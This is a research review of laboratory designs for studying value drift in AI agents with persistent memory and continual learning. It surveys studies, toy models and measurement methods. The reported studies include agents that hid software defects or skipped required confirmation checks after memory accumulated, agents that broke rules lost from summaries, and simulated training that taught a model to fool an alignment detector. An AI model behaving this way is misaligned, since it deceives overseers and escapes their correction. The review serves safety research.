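# Laboratory designs for studying value drift in AI agents with memory and continual learning

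## What value drift is and what an experiment on it must show

Value drift is a gradual, lasting change in what an AI agent favours when considerations conflict. The change appears across tasks, and neither the developer nor the user asked for it. Until recently the idea was mostly theoretical, because AI systems carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Many agents now keep notes about their work and read them later, so an agent that has been in use for six months can differ from the one its developer tested. Researchers want to produce this change in the laboratory, where they can watch it happen and find its cause.

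### How an agent carries experience forward

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, determine how likely it is to give each possible reply. An agent is such a model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a file editor or an email account, and act over many steps. The model works from a context window, the text it can process at once, which holds its instructions, the user's requests and the results of its own actions. A session is one continuous run in a single context window. The next session starts from the same weights with an empty window and no trace of the last session, unless the agent has stored something. Stored text that the model reads in later sessions is called persistent memory.

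*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses "continual learning" for any of three ways a released system adapts to experience, and contrasts all of them with a frozen system.

| Level | What changes with experience | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over, even between turns | A model that answers each query separately |
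| In-context (CL1) | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes account of earlier turns |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store, with weights fixed | Across sessions | An agent that keeps notes or skill files |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or the agent's architecture | Across sessions | A coding assistant that trains on users' corrections |

One agent can combine several levels. Some writers use the term more narrowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reserves it for changes to the weights, because people can delete a harmful document but do not know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. The wider sense is more useful for value drift because many agents with stored notes already exist.

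Pacchiardi and colleagues also define notation for these systems. After turn $t$ of session $s$, the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which can include past inputs and outputs, memories and weights. An update mechanism changes this state in response to the input $x_{s,t}$, the system's own output $y_{s,t}$ and the feedback $r_{s,t}$ from its surroundings. Given a new input $x$, the system draws its reply from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, so its answers to the same question can change as its state changes. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every $s$ and $t$. A system that learns only in context returns to its starting state at the beginning of each session, so it cannot show a change that lasts from one session to the next.

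The state is a poor thing to measure because it has a huge number of dimensions, most of which correspond to nothing recognisable in behaviour, and because it cannot be compared between systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead project it onto a much smaller behavioural profile $b_{s,t}$, similar to how psychologists describe people by their traits. The profile consists of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses a request), which include values. It excludes factual knowledge $K_{s,t}$ and affordances $A_{s,t}$ (the tools and permissions available at the time), although both affect behaviour. An evaluator can only estimate $b_{s,t}$, because the number of tests is limited and the system's replies vary by chance.

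### Why testing the released version is not enough

A safety test before release estimates the starting profile, $b_0$. Every user of a frozen system interacts with that profile, but in a system that learns, $b_0$ describes only where each copy starts before it encounters different users, tasks and tool results.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, users sometimes push back on its refusals. Some are security professionals with a legitimate need, and many others are annoyed developers. If CodeBot's weights update towards whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who push back are usually honest, and over thousands of interactions it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. This thought experiment shows only that the process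 is coherent, but that is enough to show that passing a test at release doesn't guarantee safe behaviour six months later.

More frequent testing only partly helps. Nobody can test every copy thoroughly after every update, and an agent that learns from its tests may learn to pass them, so evaluators have to suspend learning in the copy they test. Evaluators could instead give the agent a large artificial memory before release. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers this proposal and concludes that making the memory large enough is easier than reproducing the chains of cause and effect that run through months of real use. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds that evaluators cannot simulate the cumulative selection that determines which memories survive.

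Evidence so far suggests that reading an agent's notes is a weaker check on value drift than one would hope. If an agent learns only by writing text, people can read, edit or remove that text, and the first of those essays is cautiously optimistic that ordinary audits will suffice for such agents when their updates stay within bounds. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) had agents write notes during harmless coding chores and rated how far each note went beyond what the user had said. The ratings did not consistently predict how often the agents later acted unsafely, so researchers still have to run the agent with its memory in place and observe what it does.

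### Drift and the changes that resemble it

An agent that keeps the books for a small firm might, at release, report an unexplained discrepancy on the last day of the month even though this makes it miss the deadline. Four months later, after people have thanked it for on-time accounts and been irritated by its queries, it might file on time and leave such a discrepancy out. If it has also begun to put punctuality ahead of disclosure when it plans deliveries and reviews code, and still does so in new sessions after the pressure has stopped, its values have drifted. If the owner had told it to put deadlines first, the same behaviour would be obedience rather than drift.

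A single odd answer is not evidence for or against value drift. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's values as a probability distribution and separates an underlying core from its expression, which varies with the context and with the path the model's reasoning takes. The practical advice to look for a shift in the whole distribution of choices is sound whether or not models have such a core.

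"Goal drift" is a related term with a different meaning. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio, gave them a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, and then sent them messages that favoured profit. Every model strayed to some degree, though the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. The goal came from the experimenters' instructions and lasted only as long as the context window, so their score measures how well an agent follows an instruction within one session. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports "value drift" in 1.9 per cent of cases for its most stable model and 6.4 per cent for its least stable, on the stricter of two criteria, but these values belonged to personas that the models played in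 simulated conversations.

Five other changes can pass for value drift in an agent's behaviour.

The simplest case is a changed belief. A purchasing agent stops using a supplier after reading that the supplier forges safety certificates. In the notation, $K$ has changed but the propensities have not. The same applies to mistaken beliefs. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort an agent's record of how strongly a user prefers something. The agent may then faithfully serve the wrong wishes.

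An agent can also forget an instruction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then let the program compress the session's history into a summary, as agent programs routinely do. Across seven models, the violation rate rose from 0 to 30 per cent. The agents never broke the rule when the summary had kept it. One model broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Restoring the rule is the natural test for forgetting, but an agent that then obeys may still have drifted, because an agent whose values had changed might still obey a rule placed in front of it.

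Lost skill can look like value drift. A code reviewer that lets security holes through may have come to care less about security, or it may no longer be able to find the holes. Experimenters can distinguish the two by asking it to find them when it has no deadline or other competing aim.

Users often notice a change in tone first. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models in long coding sessions lose the helpful-assistant manner their developers trained into them, and that a single well-chosen exchange restores it. The study measures register, the manner of speaking, and an agent can become curt while still making the same choices as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues count style among the propensities, so a change in $b_{s,t}$ is not necessarily a change in values.

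Role adoption is the most troublesome look-alike for value drift. The model acts like the character its context suggests, without any lasting change. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played "Worker C" on a text-processing team. For half of them, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explanation. These models then expressed less faith in the social system, by about 2 to 5 per cent on a seven-point scale. A model trained on human writing can imitate how a worn-out employee talks, and the researchers accept "roleplaying" as a fair description of this behavior.

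In a follow-up, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves, and the instances that read notes from the grinding condition also shifted, although their own work was light. The note lasts, but it may only re-create the role of a worn-out worker at the start of each session. A survey about unions and inequality cannot settle this, because an agent playing that role would answer those questions differently. A test in an unrelated job, where the role suggests no particular choice, would be more informative. If memory re-created the role in every session and the role affected every task, there would be little practical reason not to call the result value drift.

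### What a convincing demonstration needs

Biologists study disease in model organisms, such as mice and fruit flies bred to have it. AI safety researchers use the same term for an AI system they build to have a suspected failure so that they can study that failure. They usually train the failure into the system, but for value drift this leaves out most of what they want to learn. If they write a new value into an agent's memory or weights, they can see how an agent with that value behaves, but not whether ordinary work would ever have produced the value.

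If an experiment simply leaves the agent to work, its values may not change, and a null result after forty sessions is weak evidence about what would happen after four hundred. Change may also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that harmful behaviour learned through memory could appear abruptly, triggered by particular incidents. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, after a single session of legitimate test repair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hid software defects in 52 per cent of later cases, compared with 11 per cent without memory. A sudden change can do as much damage as a slow one, but it looks more like a lesson drawn from one event than like drift. How the agent learns also matters, because a note lasts as long as its file but usually concerns one kind of task, while weight updates can affect many tasks and may damage the agent's skills.

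A demonstration of value drift would be convincing if it met these conditions:

1. The agent's own experience produces the change. Nobody trains, writes or orders the new value in.
2. The change builds up over several measurement points.
3. It lasts into fresh sessions, after the work that produced it has stopped.
4. It appears in tasks unlike that work, and in what the agent chooses when two considerations conflict as well as in what it says about itself.
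5. A frozen twin, a copy that does the same work but whose memory and weights cannot change, does not show it.
6. Changed belief, forgotten instructions, lost skill, changed tone and role adoption do not explain it.

Some evidence supports the second half of the fourth condition. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) tested AI companions in 2,008 conversations and found that questionnaire results did not match the companions' turn-by-turn behaviour.

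As of late 2026, no published model organism appears to meet all six conditions. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a collection of research proposals, still lists model organisms of goal shifts as an open project. Several experiments come close to meeting some of the conditions.

Liang and colleagues have the best evidence that experience can change an agent's behaviour and that the change generalises. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding tasks, and the agents wrote notes about it. In later high-stakes simulations, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 66 to 81 per cent of episodes, up from a baseline below 1 per cent, and did so about as often in everyday-life tasks as in coding. But a note from a single session is enough to produce the effect, and a typical note records what the user wants, so the agent may have an exaggerated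 belief about the user's wishes rather than different values.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same tasks to agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or skills after feedback and to frozen twins that cannot. This comparison is the study's strength. However, the procedure revises the test tasks to find cases where the self-updating agent fails and its twin stays safe, so the results show that such failures exist but not how often ordinary work would lead to them. The tests also score breaches of safety rules, such as disclosing private records, which an agent can commit without any change in what it favours.

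Two further studies look at how agents describe themselves. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let 25 agents with assigned personalities revise their own stated values and moral boundaries while competing for water in a simulated world. They recorded the revisions at fixed intervals, so the changes can be followed over time. They state that a revised self-description does not show a lasting value, and they have not yet run a comparison without assigned personalities, which would help to explain the revisions. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), the experimenter replaced a cautious self-description with a decisive one, let memory accumulate, and then restored the original. Behaviour did not return to its baseline, so some effect of the edit had persisted in memory. However, the experimenter made the initial change, and a preference for brisk answers with few caveats is at least partly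 a matter of tone rather than values.

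## Rival explanations of why an agent's values would move or hold

An experiment on value drift needs a prediction that can fail, and "the agent's values may change" is compatible with any result. Several more specific explanations predict different curves for a value score plotted against the number of updates, where an update is either a round of training or a session that adds notes to the agent's memory. For an agent that keeps a firm's books, the score might be how often it reports a discrepancy when doing so means missing a deadline.

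### Small changes that add up

On the simplest account, each update nudges the score slightly up or down at random, and nothing undoes the nudge. Mathematicians call this a random walk. If $x_n$ is the departure from the released agent's score after $n$ updates, then

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + e_n$$

where $e_n$ is a random step with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of independent steps add, so after 100 updates the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and after 400 it is 20.

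Now suppose that something pulls the agent back, so that only 90 per cent of any departure survives the next update:

$$x_{n+1} = 0.9\,x_n + e_n$$

The variance $v$ settles where $v = 0.81v + 1$, which gives $v \approx 5.3$ and a standard deviation of about 2.3. It stays there however long the agent works.

In both cases the average departure is zero, so a plot of only the mean of fifty agents would be flat even if individual agents had moved a long way. Researchers therefore also have to measure the spread between agents. Short experiments also make the two processes hard to distinguish. After 10 updates the standard deviations are 3.2 and 2.2, and noise in the tests could easily hide that difference.

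The two processes differ more if every update also adds 0.1 in one direction. The random walk's average reaches 10 after 100 updates and keeps rising, while the average of the process with a pull levels off at 1.

In some fine-tuning experiments (further training of a finished model), traits seem to change without a common direction. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on worked solutions to mathematics or programming problems, then tested traits such as truthfulness, flattery and acceptance of shutdown. Scores moved by 5.0 percentage points on average. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 28 went up and 30 went down. This split could reflect random changes, or training that reliably pushes each trait in its own direction. Repeating the training with the examples in a different order would help distinguish these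 explanations, because random changes would differ between runs.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

A random walk can take an agent's values anywhere, including somewhere better. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a stronger claim, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It applies to an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it acts on the values its developer intended. According to the hypothesis, if the developer's tests are fixed and unreliable, enough successive modifications will generally make the system misaligned, even if the developer selects for alignment along the way.

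The argument is an analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is a specific arrangement, with the fast molecules concentrated in one place, and random motion spreads the heat out. Alignment is also a specific arrangement, so haphazard changes to weights or memory should tend to destroy it. A burner keeps the pot warm until the gas runs out. Developers keep a system aligned by testing it and correcting what fails, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that this can also stop working. A language model trained for long enough against a fixed scoring model learns to exploit the scorer's flaws, which is why researchers stop early. Drift might similarly lead to misalignment that a fixed set of alignment tests misses.

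A short calculation shows how the gaps add up. Suppose each update has a 1 per cent chance of making an aligned agent drift, and the developer catches and reverses 95 per cent of such changes. The chance of undetected drift is then $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$ per update, and over 1,000 updates it is

$$1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 0.39$$

or about 39 per cent. After 100 updates it is only 5 per cent, and after 5,000 it is 92 per cent. Better tests buy time: if they miss 1 per cent of drift instead of 5, the figure at 1,000 updates falls to about 10 per cent. But any constant miss rate above zero leads to the same place eventually. The calculation assumes that the rates never change and that an agent which has drifted undetected never drifts back, and both assumptions are open to dispute. It also treats drift as a switch that flips once, whereas a random walk is a sum of small steps. Averaged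 over many agents, both can look gradual, so a researcher needs each agent's own trajectory to tell which has happened.

Clymer and colleagues raise the most damaging objection to their own argument. Developers will notice and correct obvious misalignment, so a system would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden. But hidden misalignment, like alignment, is a specific arrangement, so it is unclear why systems would drift from alignment into hidden misalignment rather than the other way round.

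One possible explanation for why an agent's values would move is the counting argument, which holds that far more goals are compatible with hiding misalignment than with being aligned. For the argument to apply to a network's weights, three claims must be true. First, the settings that produce hidden misalignment must vastly outnumber the aligned ones. Second, the two groups must be connected by paths on which training performance never dips, or training would block the move. Third, long training must tend to end in the larger group wherever it starts. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

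The indirect evidence is mixed. In favour of the hypothesis, they cite the trading agents of Arike and colleagues and work showing that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety training. Against it, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose written reasoning appears mostly benign even though its developer did not train it to be harmless or honest. Most of the misbehaviour they have seen in models resembles the behaviour of characters in the training text, or habits that rewards reinforced, more than the pursuit of goals that a model arrived at by chance.

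They also ran a small test, fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on ordinary instruction-following data, which neither rewards nor punishes alignment, and giving it dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving itself. Llama barely changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, a pattern the hypothesis does not predict and they could not explain. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents, though it might describe more capable ones better.

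That verdict concerns drift toward hidden and dangerous goals, but a bookkeeping agent could come to put punctuality ahead of disclosure even if the counting argument is entirely false.

### Two toy models of drift under selection

Clymer and colleagues built two simple simulations to see how fast drift might happen. In one, 10,000 agents start out aligned. Each agent has its own probability of drifting at each step, and is either detectable or undetectable once it has drifted. The developer replaces every detectable misaligned agent with an aligned one, whose traits are drawn from those present in the current population.

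The aligned share of this population falls surprisingly slowly. It declines with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 40 and 80. This happens because agents that drift quickly are caught early, and agents that drift slowly make up more and more of the population. The result depends heavily on the starting mix. If few agents begin with a drift probability near zero, undetectable misalignment builds up before drift slows.

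A group of agents that differ in how prone they are to drift produces a flattening curve like this even if none are removed, because the most prone agents drift first. An experimenter should therefore be cautious when interpreting such a curve.

The other simulation concerns training by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that reduces an error score. The model has just four numbers: its capability, its alignment $a$, and the bias $b$ and noisiness of a detector that reads its alignment. The detector reports

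$$\min\bigl(1,\ (a + b)\cdot \varepsilon\bigr)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random factor centred on 1. A model that is 80 per cent aligned, with a bias of 10 points, reads as 90 per cent. Training rewards capability and the detector's reading, and occasionally gives a tiny nudge against alignment.

Over the run, the detector increasingly overstates alignment, and alignment falls unnoticed. The researchers isolated two causes by switching off the nudges in one run and the noise in another. First, false alarms lower the reward, so training raises the detector's bias, which makes them less frequent. Second, when the detector catches real misalignment, the correction raises both alignment and bias, leaving the detector slightly less accurate each time. Alignment no longer falls to zero if fooling the detector reduces capability enough, as it might if the detector relied on internal representations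 that the model needs for its tasks.

This mechanism operates only if the detector's readings feed back into training. A laboratory can therefore test for it by setting aside some value tests that are never used in training and checking whether their scores diverge from the scores that training uses.

### Pressure from the job

When users reward some of an agent's behaviour and discourage the rest, the resulting change is poorly described as random. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats deployment as another phase of training, in which the objective is to do well at whatever job the agent has. Unlike the training data that developers choose, these jobs are not selected with alignment in mind. The essay compares this with people whose pay depends on billable hours, who may become less honest about their time, and with salespeople, who often get better at manipulation.

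On this account, agents with the same job should move in the same direction, so their average values should shift even if the agents stay similar to one another. The shift should level off once doing more of the rewarded behaviour earns no extra reward. It should also reverse if the incentive reverses. For example, if one group of bookkeeping agents gets praise for speed and another for thoroughness, the two groups should move apart. Experiments that reward agents as they gain experience can test this directly.

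Rewards do not necessarily change a model's values. When Elcock and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the same models for correct answers, the alignment scores moved by 1.5 points on average, much less than when the models were trained on worked solutions. But rewarding correct mathematics does not encourage any new values, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of rewards from an impatient manager.

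*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets no upper limit on how far a model's written reasoning can stray from ordinary language, because only the final answer earns reward. Training on a fixed set of examples does set a limit. By analogy, an agent's values may be free to change if they don't affect the rewards for its job, though the lack of a limit wouldn't itself cause them to change.

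### Reflection and new beliefs

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His main human example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions decides that they are all really about welfare, concludes that honesty matters only as a means to welfare, and starts lying when lying promotes it. An AI that valued both appearing trustworthy and forming emotional bonds with people might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over them.

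Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism (keeping the values one already has). He expects early human-level AI to be more conservative than people are. He also describes an opposite process, concretization, in which a broad value narrows. For example, an AI that values resources but is trained only where money is the resource may end up valuing money. He acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative.

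Commenters on Ngo's essay questioned why systematization would happen at all. If an agent values three things and finds a simple rule that generates all three, it could use the rule as a shortcut and still care about the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are not well defined where they conflict, so an agent that wants an answer in those cases has to revise them. Another commenter suggested that the agent could instead settle each conflict separately and accumulate exceptions, as expert chess players do. Researchers could test these explanations by measuring how many rules are needed to describe an agent's choices, which should fall with systematization and rise with case-by-case repair.

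The predicted pattern is a long period of stability followed by a sudden change in values. An unfamiliar situation or a conflict between goals may trigger the change, so an experiment made up of routine tasks might never show it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that an agent with memory can keep the conclusions it reaches. The little direct evidence so far favours stability. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own instructions, and a stated core of honesty, clarity and curiosity survived even 100 rewrites, though he measured the text of the instructions and not the models' behaviour. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* doubts that value drift is a real problem in current models, but argues that they are good enough for researchers to start developing the measurements.

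Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a new belief can have the same effect without changing the agent's values. For example, an agent committed to being helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and store that conclusion in memory. The wording of its commitments would stay the same, but it would apply them very differently. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

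This case is hard to classify as a change in belief or a change in values. A belief about who counts as a person can affect almost every task, whereas learning that one supplier forges certificates affects one purchase, and a developer may not care which label applies. The distinction still matters to an experimenter because it suggests a test. If correcting the belief restores the old choices, the underlying value had not changed. Herd expects the change to be slow in some cases and quick in others, and thinks researchers could test for it in text-based simulations without waiting for more competent agents. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, he extends the worry to agents that reason about their tasks and notice how uncertain their own top-level goals are.

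### Roles that end with the context

If an agent is only playing a part, its score should depend mostly on the current context and little on how many sessions came before. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern within single conversations. They measured how close the internal activity of three open models was to their usual assistant character. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near it, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness drew them away.

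The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the latest message mattered more than the model's previous position. The earlier conversation could still have an effect, because it influences what the user says next.

If an agent's values shift because it is playing a role set by its context, its measured values should jump when the context changes and return to baseline in a neutral one. Stored notes can make this harder to test because they may re-create the role even in a neutral context. Rewriting the notes in a neutral voice, with the same facts, should remove the role but preserve any change in values that rests on those facts.

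### What might hold values in place

An agent that learns only through notes has an obvious anchor, because the notes have to outweigh the model's training afresh in every session. The best-known evidence for a settling curve comes from single conversations. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while the user increasingly asked for a chattier style, and had the same models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shops and airlines. At each turn they measured the divergence $D_t$ between the model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their standard for staying on task. It fluctuated within a band instead of climbing. They then fitted

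$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

in which a negative $b$ means that high divergence tends to fall, towards a level of $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B, $a = 15.5$ and $b = -1.05$, so the level is about 14.8.

Every fitted slope was negative, but without reminders of the goal the slopes ran from −0.96 to −1.43, much steeper than a gradual pull would suggest. For comparison, a process that keeps 90 per cent of each departure has $b = -0.1$. At −1, the divergence at one turn has no bearing on the next, and pure noise around a fixed level gives exactly that slope. The data therefore show that divergence stayed bounded, but they give little sign of a build-up for any force to restrain. Reminders lowered the estimated level for two models but raised it for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish the "context drift" they measured, a loss of relevant information, from a departure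 from intended values. Their study shows that divergence need not grow with more turns, but it can't show that an agent's values will settle over months.

Evidence for a real pull is stronger where the weights change, though the pull does not favour good values. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained small models towards safe answers and then towards unsafe ones, and in another experiment towards misaligned answers and then benign ones. Both times the models rapidly returned to their starting score, however long the first round had lasted. They explain this with a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model itself. In the simplest case, where $S$ is the probability of an acceptable answer, the rebound force is

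$$-S\,c_{+} + (1-S)\,c_{-}$$

where $c_{+}$ and $c_{-}$ measure how narrowly the model's acceptable and unacceptable answers cluster on a few wordings. A model that nearly always answers acceptably feels a pull downwards, and one that rarely does feels a pull upwards. Safety training on narrow templates should therefore wear off faster, and it did, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

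*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the "elasticity" account of Ji and colleagues. On this account, a model first learns from far more text than its later alignment training contains, so further training tends to return it to its earlier habits, and more deeply aligned models revert faster. A pull towards "trained values" could therefore move a model away from the values its developer added last.

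Developers can add their own anchor by penalizing the agent for departing from the original model's outputs. Elcock and colleagues tested such a penalty, and its strongest setting cut the average shift from 4.7 points to 2.3. The penalty also undid some improvements.

A flat curve does not prove that any of these mechanisms is at work. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers stayed level until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful, while readings of its internal state moved steadily. With reasoning switched off, its answers moved steadily too. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models whose scores had returned to baseline relearned the earlier behaviour faster than they had first learned it. An agent's recovery after being pushed away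 from its baseline is better evidence of a pull back towards it than a score that never moves.

### Predictions that can fail

More than one of these processes may operate in the same agent, so the most useful observations are those that only one explanation predicts.

| Account | Predicted curve | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|
| Random accumulation | Flat average; spread between agents grows with the square root of the number of updates | The spread doubles between 100 and 400 updates |
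| Alignment Drift Hypothesis | More agents become misaligned despite correction, while scores on the developer's tests stay high | Scores fall on tests that never influence training or selection |
| Deployment rewards | Agents with the same job move the same way, then level off | Reversing the incentive reverses the direction |
| Value systematization | A flat stretch, then a step, after which fewer rules describe the agent's choices | The step follows reflection on a conflict; copies that do the same work without reflecting do not show it |
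| New belief | A change wherever the belief applies, often sudden | Correcting that belief alone restores the earlier choices |
| Role adoption | Jumps with the context; no growth with the number of sessions | The same facts in a neutral voice remove the change |
| Pull back to trained values | Spread levels off; departures shrink | After a deliberate push in either direction, the score returns without correction |

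## Choosing value measures that can be repeated for months

To test these predictions, researchers need a value score that means the same thing in the sixth month as in the first. They can question the agent about its attitudes, make it choose between options, watch what it does when a job puts two values in conflict, have another model rate its transcripts, or measure the network's internal activity. Each method becomes unreliable in a different way over a long study. The evidence favours basing the main score on the choices the agent makes during tasks and using the other methods as checks.

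### Attitude questionnaires

A questionnaire has the agent rate its agreement with statements such as "I would rather be late than leave something out". It takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so researchers often use it first, as they did with the overworked agents. But *The Personality Illusion* reports that models' self-reported traits did not reliably predict their behaviour. Giving a model a persona moved its self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did. An agent whose notes describe it as hard-nosed could therefore show a large change in its questionnaire scores over time while doing its job exactly as before.

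*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* criticizes such studies for relying on broad personality traits, which predict particular acts only weakly even in people. It compares these traits with questions about the intention to do one specific thing. Designers lose nothing by using the more specific questions. For example, "Would you report an unexplained discrepancy if the accounts were due tomorrow?" is a better item than "Are you conscientious?"

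Chance and question order also affect the score. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) deals with this by giving an 18-item questionnaire five times in shuffled order and taking the median for each trait. It then measures the same traits through choices in scenarios and through free answers, which a judge model scores three times. If a trait scores the same in all three formats, the format probably did not produce the result.

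Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured both statements and actions. They recorded each model's position on a question, had the model debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, read political books, or do web research, and then tested it again. To measure behaviour, they gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. For example, a model that had given its view on banning single-use plastics might have to choose utensils.

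After the debates, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent, but their actions changed about equally often, in 40.6 and 40.0 per cent of cases. A questionnaire alone would have made Claude look twice as stable as GPT-5. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated position in 13.0 per cent of cases and its actions in 25.6 per cent. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions moved in the first few rounds and then settled, while behaviour kept changing. A study that stops once questionnaire answers level off may therefore miss later changes in behaviour.

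These percentages may overstate how much the models changed. A model that gives its usual answer 90 per cent of the time will give different answers on two askings in $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18$ per cent of cases, even if it hasn't changed. Geng and colleagues also tested the models immediately after the activity, so their results do not show that any shift lasts into a new session.

ANCHOR, Wu's audit of AI companions, found a similar mismatch in conversations that covered 27 personas, nine interaction schedules, three memory settings and four models. Scores on its sealed 102-item questionnaire also depended on the evaluator. In a separate memory test, the companions correctly answered only 44.4 per cent of questions about the course of the relationship, and their recall of the user's state was close to chance for four options. An agent with such a poor memory may act against a user's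 wishes because it has forgotten them, so a drift study should test recall separately from values. Wu likewise advises against combining these results into a single stability score.

### Forced choices and utility models

Researchers can instead present two options and make the agent pick one. With enough pairs, they can fit a utility model, which gives each option a number $u$ so that larger gaps predict more consistent choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

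$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

If the bookkeeping agent picks disclosure over punctuality in 80 per cent of comparable dilemmas, the gap between their utilities is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If it later does so in 60 per cent, the gap falls to 0.41. How well the utilities fit the agent's choices is also informative, because no set of utilities can describe an agent that prefers disclosure to punctuality, punctuality to privacy, and privacy to disclosure.

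Only the gaps between utilities are meaningful. If the utility of disclosure falls relative to that of punctuality, researchers cannot tell which of the two changed unless the battery also compares both with other values. An agent that answers more erratically, perhaps because its memory has filled up with clutter, will choose closer to fifty-fifty on everything, so all the gaps will shrink and its values will appear to have weakened generally. If every gap shrinks by roughly the same proportion, noise is the more likely explanation, whereas a change in one preference alters some gaps much more than others.

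Designers should choose dilemmas on which the released agent is divided, because drift is harder to detect when the agent nearly always picks the same option. If the log-odds of choosing an option fall by 0.5, an agent that chose it 50 per cent of the time drops to 38 per cent, but one that chose it 98 per cent of the time drops only to about 97. Designers should also present each pair of options in both orders, since models often favour whichever comes first.

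In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences between entities predict how they act. Five leading models showed highly consistent preferences under two independent methods of asking. Although nobody had told the models to act on these preferences, the preferences predicted which donations they recommended, and all five models more often refused requests involving a less-preferred entity.

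The models' forced choices were much more weakly linked to the quality of their work than to their advice and refusals. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no significant relationship. On complex agent tasks, the researchers found no effect. Forced choices are therefore good evidence about advice and refusals, but a drift study cannot assume that a changed preference will alter how an agent does its job.

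### Choices that cost something inside a task

A more convincing test gives the agent a job in which serving one value means giving up some of another. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, is the published version of the share-trading study. Its scoring method is particularly useful because it covers what an agent fails to do as well as what it does.

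They sorted the shares into a cluster that served the agent's assigned goal and a cluster that served a competing goal. For each run they calculated the fraction $\phi$ of the available budget that the agent put into shares serving its goal:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_t \alpha(t)}{\sum_t \theta(t)}, \qquad GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

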